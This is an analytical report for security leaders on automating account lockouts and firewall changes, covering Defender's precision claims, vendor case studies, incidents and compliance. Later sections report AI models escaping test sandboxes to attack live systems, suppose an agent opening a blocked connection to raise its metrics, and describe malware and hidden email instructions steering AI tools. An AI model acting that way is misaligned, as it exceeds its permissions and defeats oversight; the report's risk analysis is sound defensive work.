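In the earlier example of the ordinary employee's account, if a wrong lockout costs $500, a delay costs $50,000 (both invented figures), and the chance of a real attack is 50%, the expected gain from automatic lockout, G, is $24,750. If a staged attack could spread from this account until the system had locked out every administrator, at a cost of $2 million, automatic lockout would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1.2% of alarms were staged.

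Suppose the system can't touch administrators and is limited to five lockouts an hour, as suggested earlier. If someone notices within the hour, D falls to about $2,500, and automatic lockout remains worthwhile until 91% of alarms are staged, even though the detector is no more accurate. An attacker could use up the five lockouts with decoys and then move to a sixth account, but this would only restore the approval step that the company would otherwise have had from the start.

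Attackers choose s, so no trial can establish a permanent value for it. More of them will try to cause a lockout if it can shut down the domain, but few will bother if it can only annoy five employees. A CISO therefore has more control over s by limiting what a lockout can do than by waiting for the product's precision to improve.

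## What deployed products report

Many organisations already let software lock accounts without approval. In a June 2025 post, Microsoft said it had disabled or contained 120,000 compromised user accounts in the previous six months. The post doesn't separate automatic lockouts from any that people approved, but presumably most came from automatic attack disruption, the Defender feature that disabled all 18 accounts in Enriquez's experiment. The feature is on by default, according to Partyka's product slides, *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (2024), and Microsoft also includes it in Defender's small-business version. In 2024 Microsoft had the largest share of the market for software that protects computers and servers, according to the research firm IDC, so its default settings affect many companies.

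This is hard to reconcile with Darktrace's survey, in which only 14% of security leaders said the AI in their SOC could act independently. Some of the others probably run Defender with its default settings and don't think of it as AI, or don't know that it can lock accounts.

### From signals to a lockout

Attack disruption works in three stages. Defender first combines signals from devices, sign-ins, email and cloud applications into a single incident. In the finance manager's case, the 3 a.m. sign-in, the forwarding rule and a phishing link she clicked the day before would become one incident. Defender then works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls, and finally acts on them. In a playbook the customer writes the conditions for acting, but in attack disruption they come from Microsoft's researchers and a mixture of machine-learning models, including decision trees, neural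 networks and small language models.

Microsoft's manual lists four main actions. The last column below applies them to the finance manager, supposing she is innocent.

| Action | What Defender does | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Disable user | Switches off the account in the company's directory, in Entra ID or in both | Email, files and every application that depends on the account |
| Contain user | Makes protected devices refuse the account's connections | Shared folders and remote access to other machines, but probably not web email |
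| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device | Her laptop's connections to the company's protected machines |
| Isolate device (in preview) | Cuts the device off from almost everything except security services | Her laptop's network connection, though she can still use her phone |

Disabling an account blocks it wherever the directory controls access, but not always immediately. Partyka's slides include a phishing attack on a Swedish construction company in March 2024. They appear to show that the attacker signed in at about 9:43 and that the account was disabled in Entra ID at 10:15, after the change synced from the company's own directory. An attacker as fast as Snarky Spider would have taken the data long before then.

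Containing a user leaves the account valid and relies on each protected device to block it. This suits ransomware, which spreads from machine to machine. Microsoft added the action because an attacker with a domain administrator's account can bypass many other controls, and it says containment restricts even users with the highest level of permission. Containment is less suited to invoice fraud. It probably wouldn't stop a thief who reads the finance manager's mail in a browser on his own laptop, because he never touches a protected device.

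Defender can also block network addresses. In an announcement about its ranking by the research firm Gartner, Microsoft (2025) described an extension that blocks malicious addresses belonging to devices the customer doesn't manage. The protected machines block the traffic themselves, and the customer's main firewall doesn't change. None of the actions in the manual edits, reorders or removes a firewall rule, so even 120,000 lockouts are no evidence of how well AI would do that.

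They are also limited evidence about AI agents, because Defender picks from a short list of actions, whereas an agent may combine tools in ways nobody planned. Microsoft seems to treat the two differently. Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, says security teams approve high-impact actions in Microsoft Perception, a newer system made up of AI agents.

### What the 99% counts

Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions. Its manual defines confidence as the precision of the detectors, measured by their signal-to-noise ratio on production data. If the figure holds for each action, up to one action in a hundred hits the wrong target. At that rate, up to 1,200 of the 120,000 accounts locked in six months would have been locked by mistake, although Microsoft describes all of them as compromised.

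By the break-even rule, 99% is good enough to act without approval if a wrong lockout costs less than 99 times as much as waiting. With the invented costs used earlier, 99% would justify acting at once on an ordinary employee's account and on the payment service, but not on the bank's main firewall.

The June 2025 post made a much stronger claim, that attack disruption acts only when it is more than 99.99% confident that an attack is under way. If 0.01% of the 120,000 lockouts were wrong, that would be about 12 mistakes. The 99.99% and 99% figures may measure different things, since a system can score cases at 99.99% confidence and be right in only 99% of them. Microsoft's manual and its 2026 post on device isolation both use 99%, which is the safer figure for planning.

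Microsoft decides whether a detection was correct by combining machine-learning models, correlation across its products and classification by experts. It doesn't list the customer's own verdict among these sources. Suppose the finance manager really was abroad and set up the forwarding rule herself. Unless somebody asks her, the main evidence for judging the lockout will be the same records that triggered it, so Microsoft will probably count it as correct. Experts can correct such mistakes in the cases they review, but Microsoft doesn't publish how many they review or how often they disagree with the software.

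The definition also concerns detectors, but a customer cares whether Defender acts on the right target. Defender can correctly detect an attack and then choose an account the attacker never used. It is unclear whether Microsoft counts that as an error.

Precision counts every mistake the same, whether it locks out an intern or the payroll service. It also hides differences between customers. For example, 100 companies might each have 100 lockouts. If every lockout is correct at 99 of them and every lockout is a mistake at the last, whose staff travel constantly, overall precision is still 99%.

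A customer can at least list the actions taken on its own network. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains where they appear, and Microsoft supplies search queries to find them. Someone then has to work out which actions were wrong. A company with only a few lockouts a year still has to rely on Microsoft's pooled figure.

The pooled figure is least informative about domain controllers, the few critical servers that check sign-ins for a whole network. In a Microsoft blog post, *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, Fenigshtein (2025) explains that these servers see little routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be real. Defender therefore acts on weaker signals there. Axelsson's formula supports this, because fewer harmless events mean fewer false alarms.

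Fenigshtein reports that the method stopped attacks several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it triggered, and in another 40% it caught attacks that Defender would previously have missed. The post gives no false-positive rate, which matters most for domain controllers because a mistake there could interrupt sign-ins for everyone. Microsoft reduces that danger by blocking only particular users or traffic on the controller and leaving its other functions running. In terms of the break-even rule, it accepts a lower p in return for a lower C. That may well be a good trade, but checking it requires an error rate for these servers.

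### Safeguards before and after a lockout

Before broad release, Microsoft runs its detectors in audit mode and then deploys them gradually, dropping any that fail its quality requirements. It also has staff on duty around the clock to respond to anomalous behaviour. Gradual deployment is a sensible defence against correlated errors, because a fault in a detector released first to 1% of customers doesn't affect the other 99%. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers* reports that a faulty update once made Defender raise false ransomware alerts for about two hours. A similar fault in a detector with permission to lock accounts, not just raise alerts, could lock out staff at many companies in one afternoon.

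Other safeguards limit the harm from a mistake. Device isolation currently covers only workstations and ends automatically after a set time. An innocent employee's laptop therefore reconnects even if nobody notices the error, but so does an infected laptop that nobody has investigated by then. Microsoft also describes user containment as temporary, but its manual lists no time limit for a disabled account, which presumably stays disabled until someone enables it.

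Customers can undo any of these actions in Defender's portal by releasing a device or enabling a user with a click. Microsoft doesn't publish how often customers do this or how long an innocent user typically waits to regain access. The number of reversals would overstate the errors, because staff also release accounts after cleaning up a real attack. Reversals within an hour, without a password reset or device cleanup, would be a better indicator of mistakes.

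Customers can exclude accounts, devices and addresses, but the manual advises against it because exclusions weaken protection. This advice is reasonable for ordinary accounts but not for emergency accounts.

### A ransomware attack through group policy

Microsoft's most detailed success story, from March 2026, is about a large educational institution with more than 2,000 devices, 33 servers and 11 domain controllers. The attacker used group policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators send settings to many machines at once. They already had a domain administrator's account when the recorded activity began, and Microsoft doesn't know how they got it.

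- **Day 1:** Working from a device the institution didn't manage, he mapped the network and tried to guess passwords. Defender raised alerts.
- **Day 2:** He stole the credentials of several more privileged accounts, created new local accounts and began moving between machines. Defender acted against five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to sign in or gain access.
- **Day 5:** With other privileged accounts, he issued a policy that switched off Defender's protections. Defender responded by temporarily stopping new policies from reaching devices. About ten minutes later he issued a second policy to install ransomware, and at the same time used stolen accounts to encrypt machines directly over the network. Defender then acted against more than a dozen further accounts and devices.

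The ransomware policy encrypted no machines. The direct attack encrypted some, but Microsoft says Defender fully protected about 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt. In all, 700 devices applied the block on new policies.

Temporarily blocking new policies is a good candidate for automatic action. If Defender had mistaken an administrator for an attacker, her update would have arrived a few hours late. The second policy came only ten minutes after the first, so the institution could have lost hundreds of machines while waiting for approval. Microsoft (2026) describes this kind of response as predicting an attacker's next move and blocking it. The prediction doesn't have to be very reliable, because a wrong guess does so little harm.

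The case is less impressive as an example of automatic account lockout. After Defender acted against five accounts on day 2, the attacker still had others and used them three days later. Microsoft says containment is meant to give security teams time to remove an intruder, so faster lockouts are of limited value if nobody follows them up. Microsoft doesn't say what the institution's team did between day 2 and day 5.

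Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. The block on new policies protected about 85% of devices from the first policy, so the attacker may have weakened Defender on the rest. Microsoft describes the 97% as a share of encryption activity in one place and a share of devices in another, and gives no count of either. If the attacker tried to encrypt 700 devices, he succeeded on about 20. Microsoft also doesn't report how often Defender has blocked legitimate policies at other customers, which a CISO would need to know before calling the feature safe.

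### Customers who let software act, and customers who don't

QNET, a direct-selling company, and AAA Washington, a motoring organisation, have let software act on live systems. Salesforce and Invisible Technologies report that they use AI to sort and investigate alerts but leave the response to people.

At QNET, someone opened a malicious file that began fetching more code from the internet. In Microsoft's timeline, Defender took 102 seconds from its first alert to decide to isolate the computer, and another 26 seconds to do it. That total of 128 seconds is well under CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time, but longer than the 27-second record. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials, which is plausible but can't be tested with one case. The executive quoted in the post says his team can now focus on the cause of an attack because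 the software has already contained it. He doesn't say how many other computers Defender has isolated, or whether any of them were harmless.

AAA Washington turned to automatic response because it had nobody on duty to handle an attack at 3 a.m. In *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response*, a guest post on Darktrace's website, the company's analyst Nichols (2022) writes that it first set Darktrace's product to require an operator's approval before each action. The software took about two weeks to learn the network, and the team soon found its actions "extremely accurate, and minimally disruptive". Nichols later mentions getting notifications of autonomous actions on his phone, so the company evidently dropped the approval step for at least some actions, but he doesn't say when or give the number of actions or errors.

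If the product took 20 actions a week for a month without a mistake, the rule of three would support only the claim that its error rate was below about 4%. That evidence could still have been enough for AAA Washington, because the product never did anything as drastic as quarantining a device.

Salesforce built its own agent to handle several hundred alerts a day. In *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage*, an interview on the company's engineering blog, Levi says the team tested it on past cases and found that it agreed with human analysts about 95% of the time. The agent gives each decision a confidence score and sends low-scoring cases to people. Staff spot-check the rest. Salesforce plans to automate responses but has not yet done so, and Levi says this will need strong safeguards against disrupting users.

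Salesforce's 95% agreement rate measures something quite different from Microsoft's 99%. If 95% of the past cases were harmless, an agent that dismissed every alert would have agreed with the analysts 95% of the time and caught no attacks. The figure would be more useful if Salesforce gave it separately for real attacks and for cases where the agent was confident. The confidence score is the part worth copying, provided someone checks whether the agent is right more often when the score is high.

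In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a writer from Exaforce, which sold its product to Invisible Technologies, reports that the customer cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved more than six full-time employees' worth of work each month. The writer argues that AI can be trusted to act, but the example given is an investigation. Exaforce's product detected suspicious activity on a machine account in Amazon's cloud and traced it to a home internet address, which turned out to belong to a shared employee workspace.

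Locking the account on the first suspicion would have stopped whatever depended on it, for no benefit. The example is therefore a good argument for letting AI investigate before anyone acts, but only an indirect one for letting it act. Faster investigation also speeds up approval, since the analyst gets the evidence with the request.

### Has anyone outside the vendors measured the errors?

Microsoft's evidence has strengths that the experiments lack. It comes from real attacks on working companies with untidy networks, and 120,000 accounts are enough to reveal fairly rare mistakes. But Microsoft produces the counts itself and chooses which cases to publish. The cases of QNET and the educational institution both ended well. Microsoft would have little reason to publish a case like Enriquez's, in which the product locked out everyone.

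Two of Microsoft's stories include something like a comparison group. In early 2024, attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers at a multinational company, which had Defender on the devices and a rival's product on the servers. In the second wave, they encrypted every server but fewer than 1% of the devices. Servers and laptops are different targets, so the products may not account for the whole difference. Fenigshtein describes a fairer comparison at another company, where some domain controllers had Defender and others had the rival's product, and the attackers encrypted only those with the rival's. A rival could perhaps find cases that went the other way, and neither story includes information about innocent users.

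Microsoft also made an error in its June 2025 post, where it claimed that a customer's likelihood of having files encrypted fell by 300% in 18 months. A likelihood can't fall by more than 100%. Microsoft probably meant that it fell to a third, since the company reported a threefold reduction in successful attacks in its July 2025 announcement. The error doesn't show that the precision figure is wrong, but it's a reason to have someone else check that figure.

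Gartner has named Microsoft a leader in endpoint protection seven times in a row, and Microsoft cites this as a sign of Defender's strength. Gartner judges vendors on their vision and ability to execute it, and describes its publications as opinion. The ranking may help a company choose a product, but it doesn't measure how often the product locks out the wrong person.

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of that. Prinos and Brush came closest to examining Defender's automatic actions from outside, but their test covered only eight machines and included no innocent users who could have been locked out.

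An auditor could measure the error rate by drawing 3,000 lockouts at random, less than a week's worth at the 2025 rate, and asking each customer what the account's owner had been doing at the time. If the true error rate is about 1%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Supporting the older claim of 99.99% would take about 30,000 lockouts with no mistakes, or six weeks' worth. The auditor should also sample administrators' and service accounts separately, because a random sample would contain few of them and a CISO has most to lose if the software is wrong about those.

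## Incidents: wrong lockouts, bad firewall changes and agents that exceeded their authority

Individual incidents show how a wrong lockout or a bad firewall change happens, who notices it and how people fix it, although the deadliest of them involved no AI. They can't establish how often Microsoft's automatic lockouts hit innocent users, and Microsoft hasn't published that figure.

### Accounts locked over a false alarm

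*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how an administrator who could not sign in to Microsoft Teams on Saturday 19 April 2025 traced the cause. Just after 05:00 UTC, a Microsoft program called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in the organisation's directory. Within two minutes, it cancelled the refresh tokens on the administrator's account. Entra ID rated the account as risky because of "leaked credentials". Other organisations had the same problem.

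Microsoft told customers that the incident had started with a different mistake. On 18 April the company discovered that its internal logs had been keeping some users' short-lived refresh tokens, when they should have kept only information about them. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts saying that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

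The alerts probably became lockouts through conditional access policies, sign-in rules that an organisation can use to block anyone Entra ID rates as high-risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an administrator who had about half a dozen users blocked after this one alert raised their risk from zero to high. All of them used a second sign-in check, and none had suspicious sign-ins. One automatic process raised a false alarm and another acted on it, but nothing in Microsoft's explanation suggests that AI made the mistake.

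Microsoft didn't say in its statement how many accounts were locked. It said the logs held tokens for "a small percentage of users", which could still be many people on a service that large. The date is also unclear, because Microsoft puts the alerts on 20 April, a day later than the date in the administrator's own log.

Users discovered the problem when they couldn't sign in. The service health page showed nothing about it, and customers received different explanations, including a regional outage that nobody had logged. Users could get back in by resetting their passwords. An administrator could also restore access by marking the user as safe in Entra ID, according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*.

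This was a correlated error, like the imagined Monday morning when a new remote-access supplier made 4,000 employees look like intruders. But Microsoft caused this one, so an organisation could have used its sign-in rule for years without a mistake and still have had accounts wrongly locked. A limit on lockouts per hour would have reduced the damage. Requiring a second, independent sign of attack would have protected the half-dozen users in TechRadar's example.

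Human approval might not have helped much. The administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros changed the password despite suspecting a false positive. An analyst woken early on a Saturday by a Microsoft warning about leaked passwords could reasonably have approved the block.

### A correct lockout that looked like an attack

The real incident behind Enriquez's experiment also happened in spring 2025, at an organisation he doesn't name. An employee typed a password into a phishing site, according to CSO Online. Within minutes Defender had disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several devices. Defender relies partly on machine-learning models, and it seems to have identified the attack correctly.

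The security analysts didn't realise that Defender had imposed the restrictions. They thought an intruder was moving through the network, or had already compromised much of it, and called in the organisation's security leaders. Only further investigation showed that Defender had made the changes. Enriquez credits Defender with interrupting the attack quickly, but argues that people can't always tell straight away that an automatic response caused what they are seeing.

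A precision figure would count this lockout as a success. The break-even rule leaves out such harm too, but an extra term can include it. If every automatic action costs an extra E in confusion and investigation, whether or not the target is innocent, acting at once is cheaper when:

p > (C + E)/(C + L)

For the ordinary employee's account, C was $500 and L was $50,000. If E, the staff time lost to an unnecessary emergency, is $5,000 (another invented figure), the threshold rises from about 1% to about 11%, which is still low enough to justify many automatic lockouts. A company can bring E close to zero by having the software tell the analyst on duty what it has just done and why, which is much cheaper than improving a detector. Prinos and Brush had to trace each blocked action in their lab to the component responsible, which an analyst has no time to do during an attack.

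### The firewall upgrade that cut off emergency calls

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls that depended on it. Optus had planned the routine upgrade weeks in advance and assessed it as low risk, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association. Optus later asked Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, to review what went wrong. She found that Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and that Nokia had then selected and approved the wrong method (RNZ, 2025).

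The outage lasted almost 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. According to AAP's *Mistakes gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*, 455 of 605 calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed. A phone that can't use its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through another one. Schott called the failure of this fallback most troubling.

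The review found that two deaths were related to the failed calls, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025). The outage was at first linked to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, and Chisholm, a government official, gave an earlier count of three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

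Optus's network operations centre received early alerts, but staff at Optus and Nokia attributed them to the upgrade itself. Five people told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, but the call centre didn't pass the warnings on. The two companies took 13 hours to understand the problem. Optus notified the government at 2:45 p.m., and seven minutes later said it had resolved the matter, mentioning up to 10 calls.

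No AI was involved. People planned the change and approved the method, and they weren't under attack or short of time. Human approval can therefore fail to prevent a disastrous firewall change, and it would be unfair to compare an AI system with an approver who never makes mistakes. But the case doesn't show that an AI agent would have done better, because an agent with the same incorrect instructions might have shut down the same equipment.

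The argument for speed also hardly applies here. Optus could have postponed a routine upgrade for a week with almost no loss, so L was close to zero. C included hundreds of failed emergency calls, and the regulator has since begun a court case with potential penalties of more than A$250 million, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). With L so small and C so large, the break-even rule would require near certainty from anyone making the change.

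Optus most needed a way to check the result of its change. Schott found that it lacked automated safeguards that should have detected the failed calls within minutes, The Edge Singapore reports. Regular test calls, with an automatic return to the old configuration if they failed, might have shortened the outage to a few minutes. Such a check works whether a person or an agent makes the change. It also catches faults that verification software such as Batfish could miss, because a network simulation doesn't include how a customer's phone behaves when the network disappears.

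### What happened at the 90 organisations

OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* makes a considerably broader claim than its original source, CrowdStrike. The headline would worry any CISO about to give an AI agent access to a firewall.

In August 2025, someone uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, a public library of code. These versions used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to write commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers who were running the malicious code.

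The AI tools in CrowdStrike's report were general tools that people run by typing commands, and the report doesn't describe them as security products. The figure of 90 counts customers with the malicious code on their systems. The report doesn't say how often the AI tools followed the attackers' instructions or how much the attackers stole. CrowdStrike (2026) publicised the report with wording that is easier to misread, saying that attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. OODA Loop's headline then called these AI tools security tools, although its text says that none of them could rewrite a firewall rule and that attackers have not yet exploited agents with that power at scale.

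The attackers here already had a program running on the machine and used the AI tools to do more with it. A security agent that can disable accounts would be much more useful to an attacker, so an organisation should run it where ordinary users' software can't give it instructions.

CrowdStrike also mentions an attack on AI used for security work, in which someone hid instructions in a phishing email to confuse the AI sorting it and make the message more likely to get through. The company says such methods have not yet proved consistently effective at scale. Tricking an AI that only sorts email lets a phishing message through, but if the AI can also lock accounts, the same trick might lock out an innocent user.

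### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their own models had exceeded their permissions. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. They reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*. The Cloud Security Alliance later described the break-in as the first publicly documented, fully autonomous attack.

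Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found cases where its models had crossed from simulated systems into real ones. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after someone misconfigured a test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber-security tests.

OpenAI called its case an "unprecedented cyber incident" and warned that similar ones could become more common as models grow more capable and autonomous, according to TechRadar's *AI has crossed a cybersecurity redline*.

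AI directly caused the break-ins, though people had also left security gaps. A security consultant writing in TechRadar regards the OpenAI case as a failure of governance and configuration as much as of technology, because the test environment should not have had a route to the internet.

These cases are weak evidence of how often a narrow security product would lock the wrong account. The laboratories were testing whether their models could break into computers, so the models had the tools and a reason to try. A product that can only end sessions and disable ordinary accounts could not attack another company, even if its model tried. Its typical mistake would be locking out the finance manager during a business trip, and tests of hacking ability don't measure how often that would happen.

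They do suggest that a CISO should not rely on the model to respect its limits. Slankamenac's advice to build limits into an agent's permissions looks better now that models at several laboratories have crossed the boundaries of their tests. But the laboratories also thought they had built barriers, and some of those had holes. If a vendor says its agent can't disable administrators, the customer should try to make it disable a test administrator's account.

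An agent can also misuse narrow permissions without exceeding them. Suppose a company lets an agent edit firewall rules to stop attacks, but judges it by how many investigations it completes. The agent could open a blocked connection to collect evidence from a suspicious machine, which its permissions allow but nobody intended. Allowing the agent to add only temporary blocks would prevent this.

### What waiting has cost

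In mid-2025 a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Scattered Spider phoned a company's help desk and got an employee's password reset. It searched the company's files for descriptions of the network, then used a second stolen account to find a password for the software that ran the company's virtual servers. Within three hours of the call, it had attached a domain controller's disk to a machine without security software and copied the database of stored passwords for the whole directory.

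If someone had locked the first account within a few minutes, the group would at least have had to find another way in. Locking it after three hours would have done little good, because by then the group had material from every account in the directory. In terms of the break-even rule, L rose sharply when the group copied the database.

But the approval step may not have been to blame. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether anyone had noticed the intruder during those three hours, or whether a lockout was waiting for approval. The group touched only one machine that had security software, so an automatic system might have had too little data to act on. The case is good evidence of the harm that three hours without containment can do, but it's weaker on how much of that time automation would have saved.

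Huntress' *Closing the Gap* describes how attackers benefited from delayed lockouts. Huntress sells a service that watches for stolen accounts, but the service could not disable Entra ID accounts copied from a customer's on-premises directory. In up to one in four identity incidents at customers with such accounts, Huntress could only end the user's sessions and leave its partner firms to disable the account by hand. Attackers often got back in before that happened, so Huntress had to report the same kind of intrusion several times in a row.

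This suggests a problem with letting software end sessions at once but requiring approval before it disables an account, a compromise that might appeal to a cautious CISO. It works only if the approval arrives before the thief signs in again. For the finance manager, ending her sessions and forcing a password reset might be a better first step, provided she has her phone.

Huntress was announcing a feature that lets it disable these accounts itself, so it had a reason to stress the harm from delay. Its figure counts the incidents in which it could only end sessions, but not how many of those attackers returned or what anyone lost as a result. The delay also arose because Huntress couldn't disable the accounts, not because it was waiting for approval, though a slow approval would have given the attacker the same opportunity.

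Microsoft similarly argues that attackers can reuse stolen credentials faster than staff can work out which ones to reset. Defender can now restrict powerful accounts whose credentials an attacker has probably obtained, before anyone has misused them. This might have helped against Scattered Spider if Defender had detected the database being copied. But it also restricts some accounts that the attacker would never have used, and CISOs have reason to ask whether Microsoft counts those as correct actions when it calculates precision.

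### Why incidents can't supply an error rate

News reports can't establish how often lockouts are mistaken, because the press covers lockouts that hit many organisations on the same morning but usually not correct ones. Microsoft's 120,000 locked accounts in six months amount to about 240,000 a year. Suppose the press reported ten mistaken lockouts in a year. If 1% of all lockouts were wrong, those ten would be among 2,400 mistakes. If only 0.01% were wrong, they would be among 24.

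Vendors choose their cases too, and they usually pick successes, as Microsoft did with QNET. Reading both kinds of report doesn't correct the bias, because both leave out the uneventful actions.

Incident reports probably also understate the harm caused by waiting for approval. The cause is obvious when software locks out innocent people, but when a thief empties an account while a request awaits approval, the company is likely to describe the incident as phishing and may never work out how much the delay contributed.

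The worst cases get the most thorough investigations. Schott's review of Optus gives the number of failed calls and the hours it took to understand the fault, whereas Microsoft's statement about Entra ID doesn't give the number of locked accounts. A CISO who relied on Optus would greatly overestimate the damage from a typical bad firewall change. Ignoring Optus would also be a mistake, because a few disasters can account for much of the average damage. To weigh them, she would need to know how many firewall changes cause no trouble, and companies have little reason to publish that.

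Anthropic's review is more useful in this respect because it looked for failures across all the test runs. An organisation can likewise check all its own lockouts for mistakes instead of waiting for complaints.

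## Who answers for a wrong action: change control, law and official guidance

An organisation that checked all its lockouts might find that software makes fewer mistakes than its analysts. Its CISO could still refuse to remove the approval step, because she would take more of the blame for the software's mistakes than she does for an analyst's.

Suppose analysts approve 30 wrong lockouts in every 1,000, and an AI system acting alone would make only 10. The organisation would be better off with the system. But colleagues mostly blame the analyst for a wrong lockout that an analyst approved, whereas they ask who let the system act alone if it makes the mistake. If the CISO gets the blame for a tenth of the analysts' mistakes and all of the system's, she answers for 3 mistakes with the approval step and 10 without it. She would be no worse off only if the system made at most a tenth as many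 mistakes as the analysts. These figures are invented, but an incentive like this may be one reason CISOs in Kai's survey cited governance as an obstacle to automation.

Sharing the decision is a cheaper way to solve this problem than keeping a better record. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said at an October conference that CISOs rarely own the business risk of deploying AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators* (2026). Deloitte, which advises companies on such matters, says a CISO can set security controls without becoming the default owner of the business outcome. Both are talking about AI throughout a company. Automatic lockout is the security team's own tool, so the CISO will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for it. But if a wrong lockout would stop payroll, the head of payroll should help decide whether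 the risk is acceptable, since she knows what the stoppage would cost.

### What the vendor would pay

Buying the system from a vendor transfers little of the risk if the contract limits the vendor's liability. Software contracts commonly cap liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose a company pays $150,000 a year for a product that wrongly disables its payment service account, at a cost of $2 million. Under such a cap, the company could recover at most 7.5% of its loss, and perhaps nothing if most of the loss is missed sales.

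A CISO could ask the vendor for a better promise, such as paying customers $500 for each wrong lockout. If 99% of the product's lockouts are correct, this would cost the vendor an average of $5 per lockout. At 99.99%, it would cost five cents. Compensation for wrong lockouts of the payment service account would average $20,000 per lockout at 99%, so a vendor might reasonably cover only ordinary accounts. Refusing to cover even those would be weak evidence against the precision figure, because the vendor might want to avoid disputes over which lockouts were wrong.

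The contract should also specify who can stop the system. In Help Net Security's *Security at AI speed*, John White of Torq, which sells security automation, warns that customers of large vendors often don't own the "kill switches" or control the recovery path. Torq competes with those vendors, but its own customers should also ask who can stop its system. If a faulty update starts locking accounts, an organisation that can turn the feature off itself will have fewer accounts locked than one that has to wait for the vendor.

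### Does PCI DSS require a person to approve every firewall change?

Many organisations put firewall changes through change control, a process for recording, approving and testing a change before anyone makes it. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires this of companies that handle payment cards. Version 4.0.1 of the standard dates from 2024 (PCI Security Standards Council, *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 4.0 to 4.0.1*, 2024).

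The rule requires changes to the configurations of network security controls (NSCs), such as firewalls, to be "approved and managed in accordance with the change control process", according to WithPCI's unofficial copy, *1.2.2 All changes to network connections and to configurations of NSCs*. It doesn't cover disabling an account, so a company could automate lockouts without affecting its compliance with this requirement.

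The sentence doesn't require a person to approve each change separately or specify when approval must happen. It therefore doesn't rule out what change managers often call a standard change, a type of low-risk change that someone approves once, with limits, and that staff or software can then repeat. A company might approve blocking a single outside address for up to an hour, at a fixed place in the firewall rules, unless the address is on a list of essential services.

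A compliance assessor would still want evidence for individual blocks. According to G5 Cybersecurity's *PCI DSS Requirement*, assessors find changes in the firewall's settings, then check the change records for proof that someone approved them. Tripwire, which sells compliance software, says that change procedures should include a reason, testing and a plan in case the change fails. The table applies these four criteria to the one-hour block and to an agent that may remove any rule it considers unnecessary.

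| Evidence | One-hour block | Removing any rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An engineer approves the type of block and its limits | An engineer approves the agent's judgement in advance, without knowing which rules it will remove |
| Reason | The alert that triggered the block | The agent's view that nobody needs the rule |
| Testing | Software checks the block against the essential services | Software can show which traffic would stop, but not whether a quarter-end job needs it |
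| Plan for failure | The block expires | Someone restores the rule from a saved copy |

The one-hour block could pass if each block's record refers to the standing approval. The removal probably shouldn't pass, because its approval is too broad to control anything. An assessor could still insist on separate approval for every change, so a company should agree the arrangement with its assessor before using it.

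PCI DSS also has a customised approach, which lets a company meet a requirement's objective in its own way. The objective here is that changes "cannot result in misconfiguration, implementation of insecure services, or unauthorized network connections", as WithPCI reproduces it. An agent with 99% precision doesn't meet that objective, because it can still make a wrong change. Limiting the agent's permissions comes closer, because an agent that can only add blocks can't open an unauthorised connection, even when it is wrong. A mistaken block might still count as a misconfiguration.

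Temporary blocks also make later reviews easier, because almost none of the blocks that expire after an hour are left to check. G5 Cybersecurity says companies must review their firewall rules at least every six months, and should consider doing so more often if they make many changes. An agent that adds 20 permanent blocks a week would leave 520 for the next six-month review, and someone would have to find out why each one exists.

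### Separation of duties and emergency changes

Change control usually separates duties, so the person who requests a change isn't the one who approves it. An AI agent that detects an attack, writes a firewall rule and applies it without approval fills both roles. If planted text misleads the agent while it is detecting the attack, nobody else is there to catch the mistake before the rule takes effect.

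One remedy is to have a second agent check the first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The benefit depends on how independent the agents are. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad rules and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If the checkers are copies of the same language model reading the same planted text, nearly 10% may get past both. Software that compares the rule with a list of essential connections is a better second check, because persuasive wording doesn't affect it.

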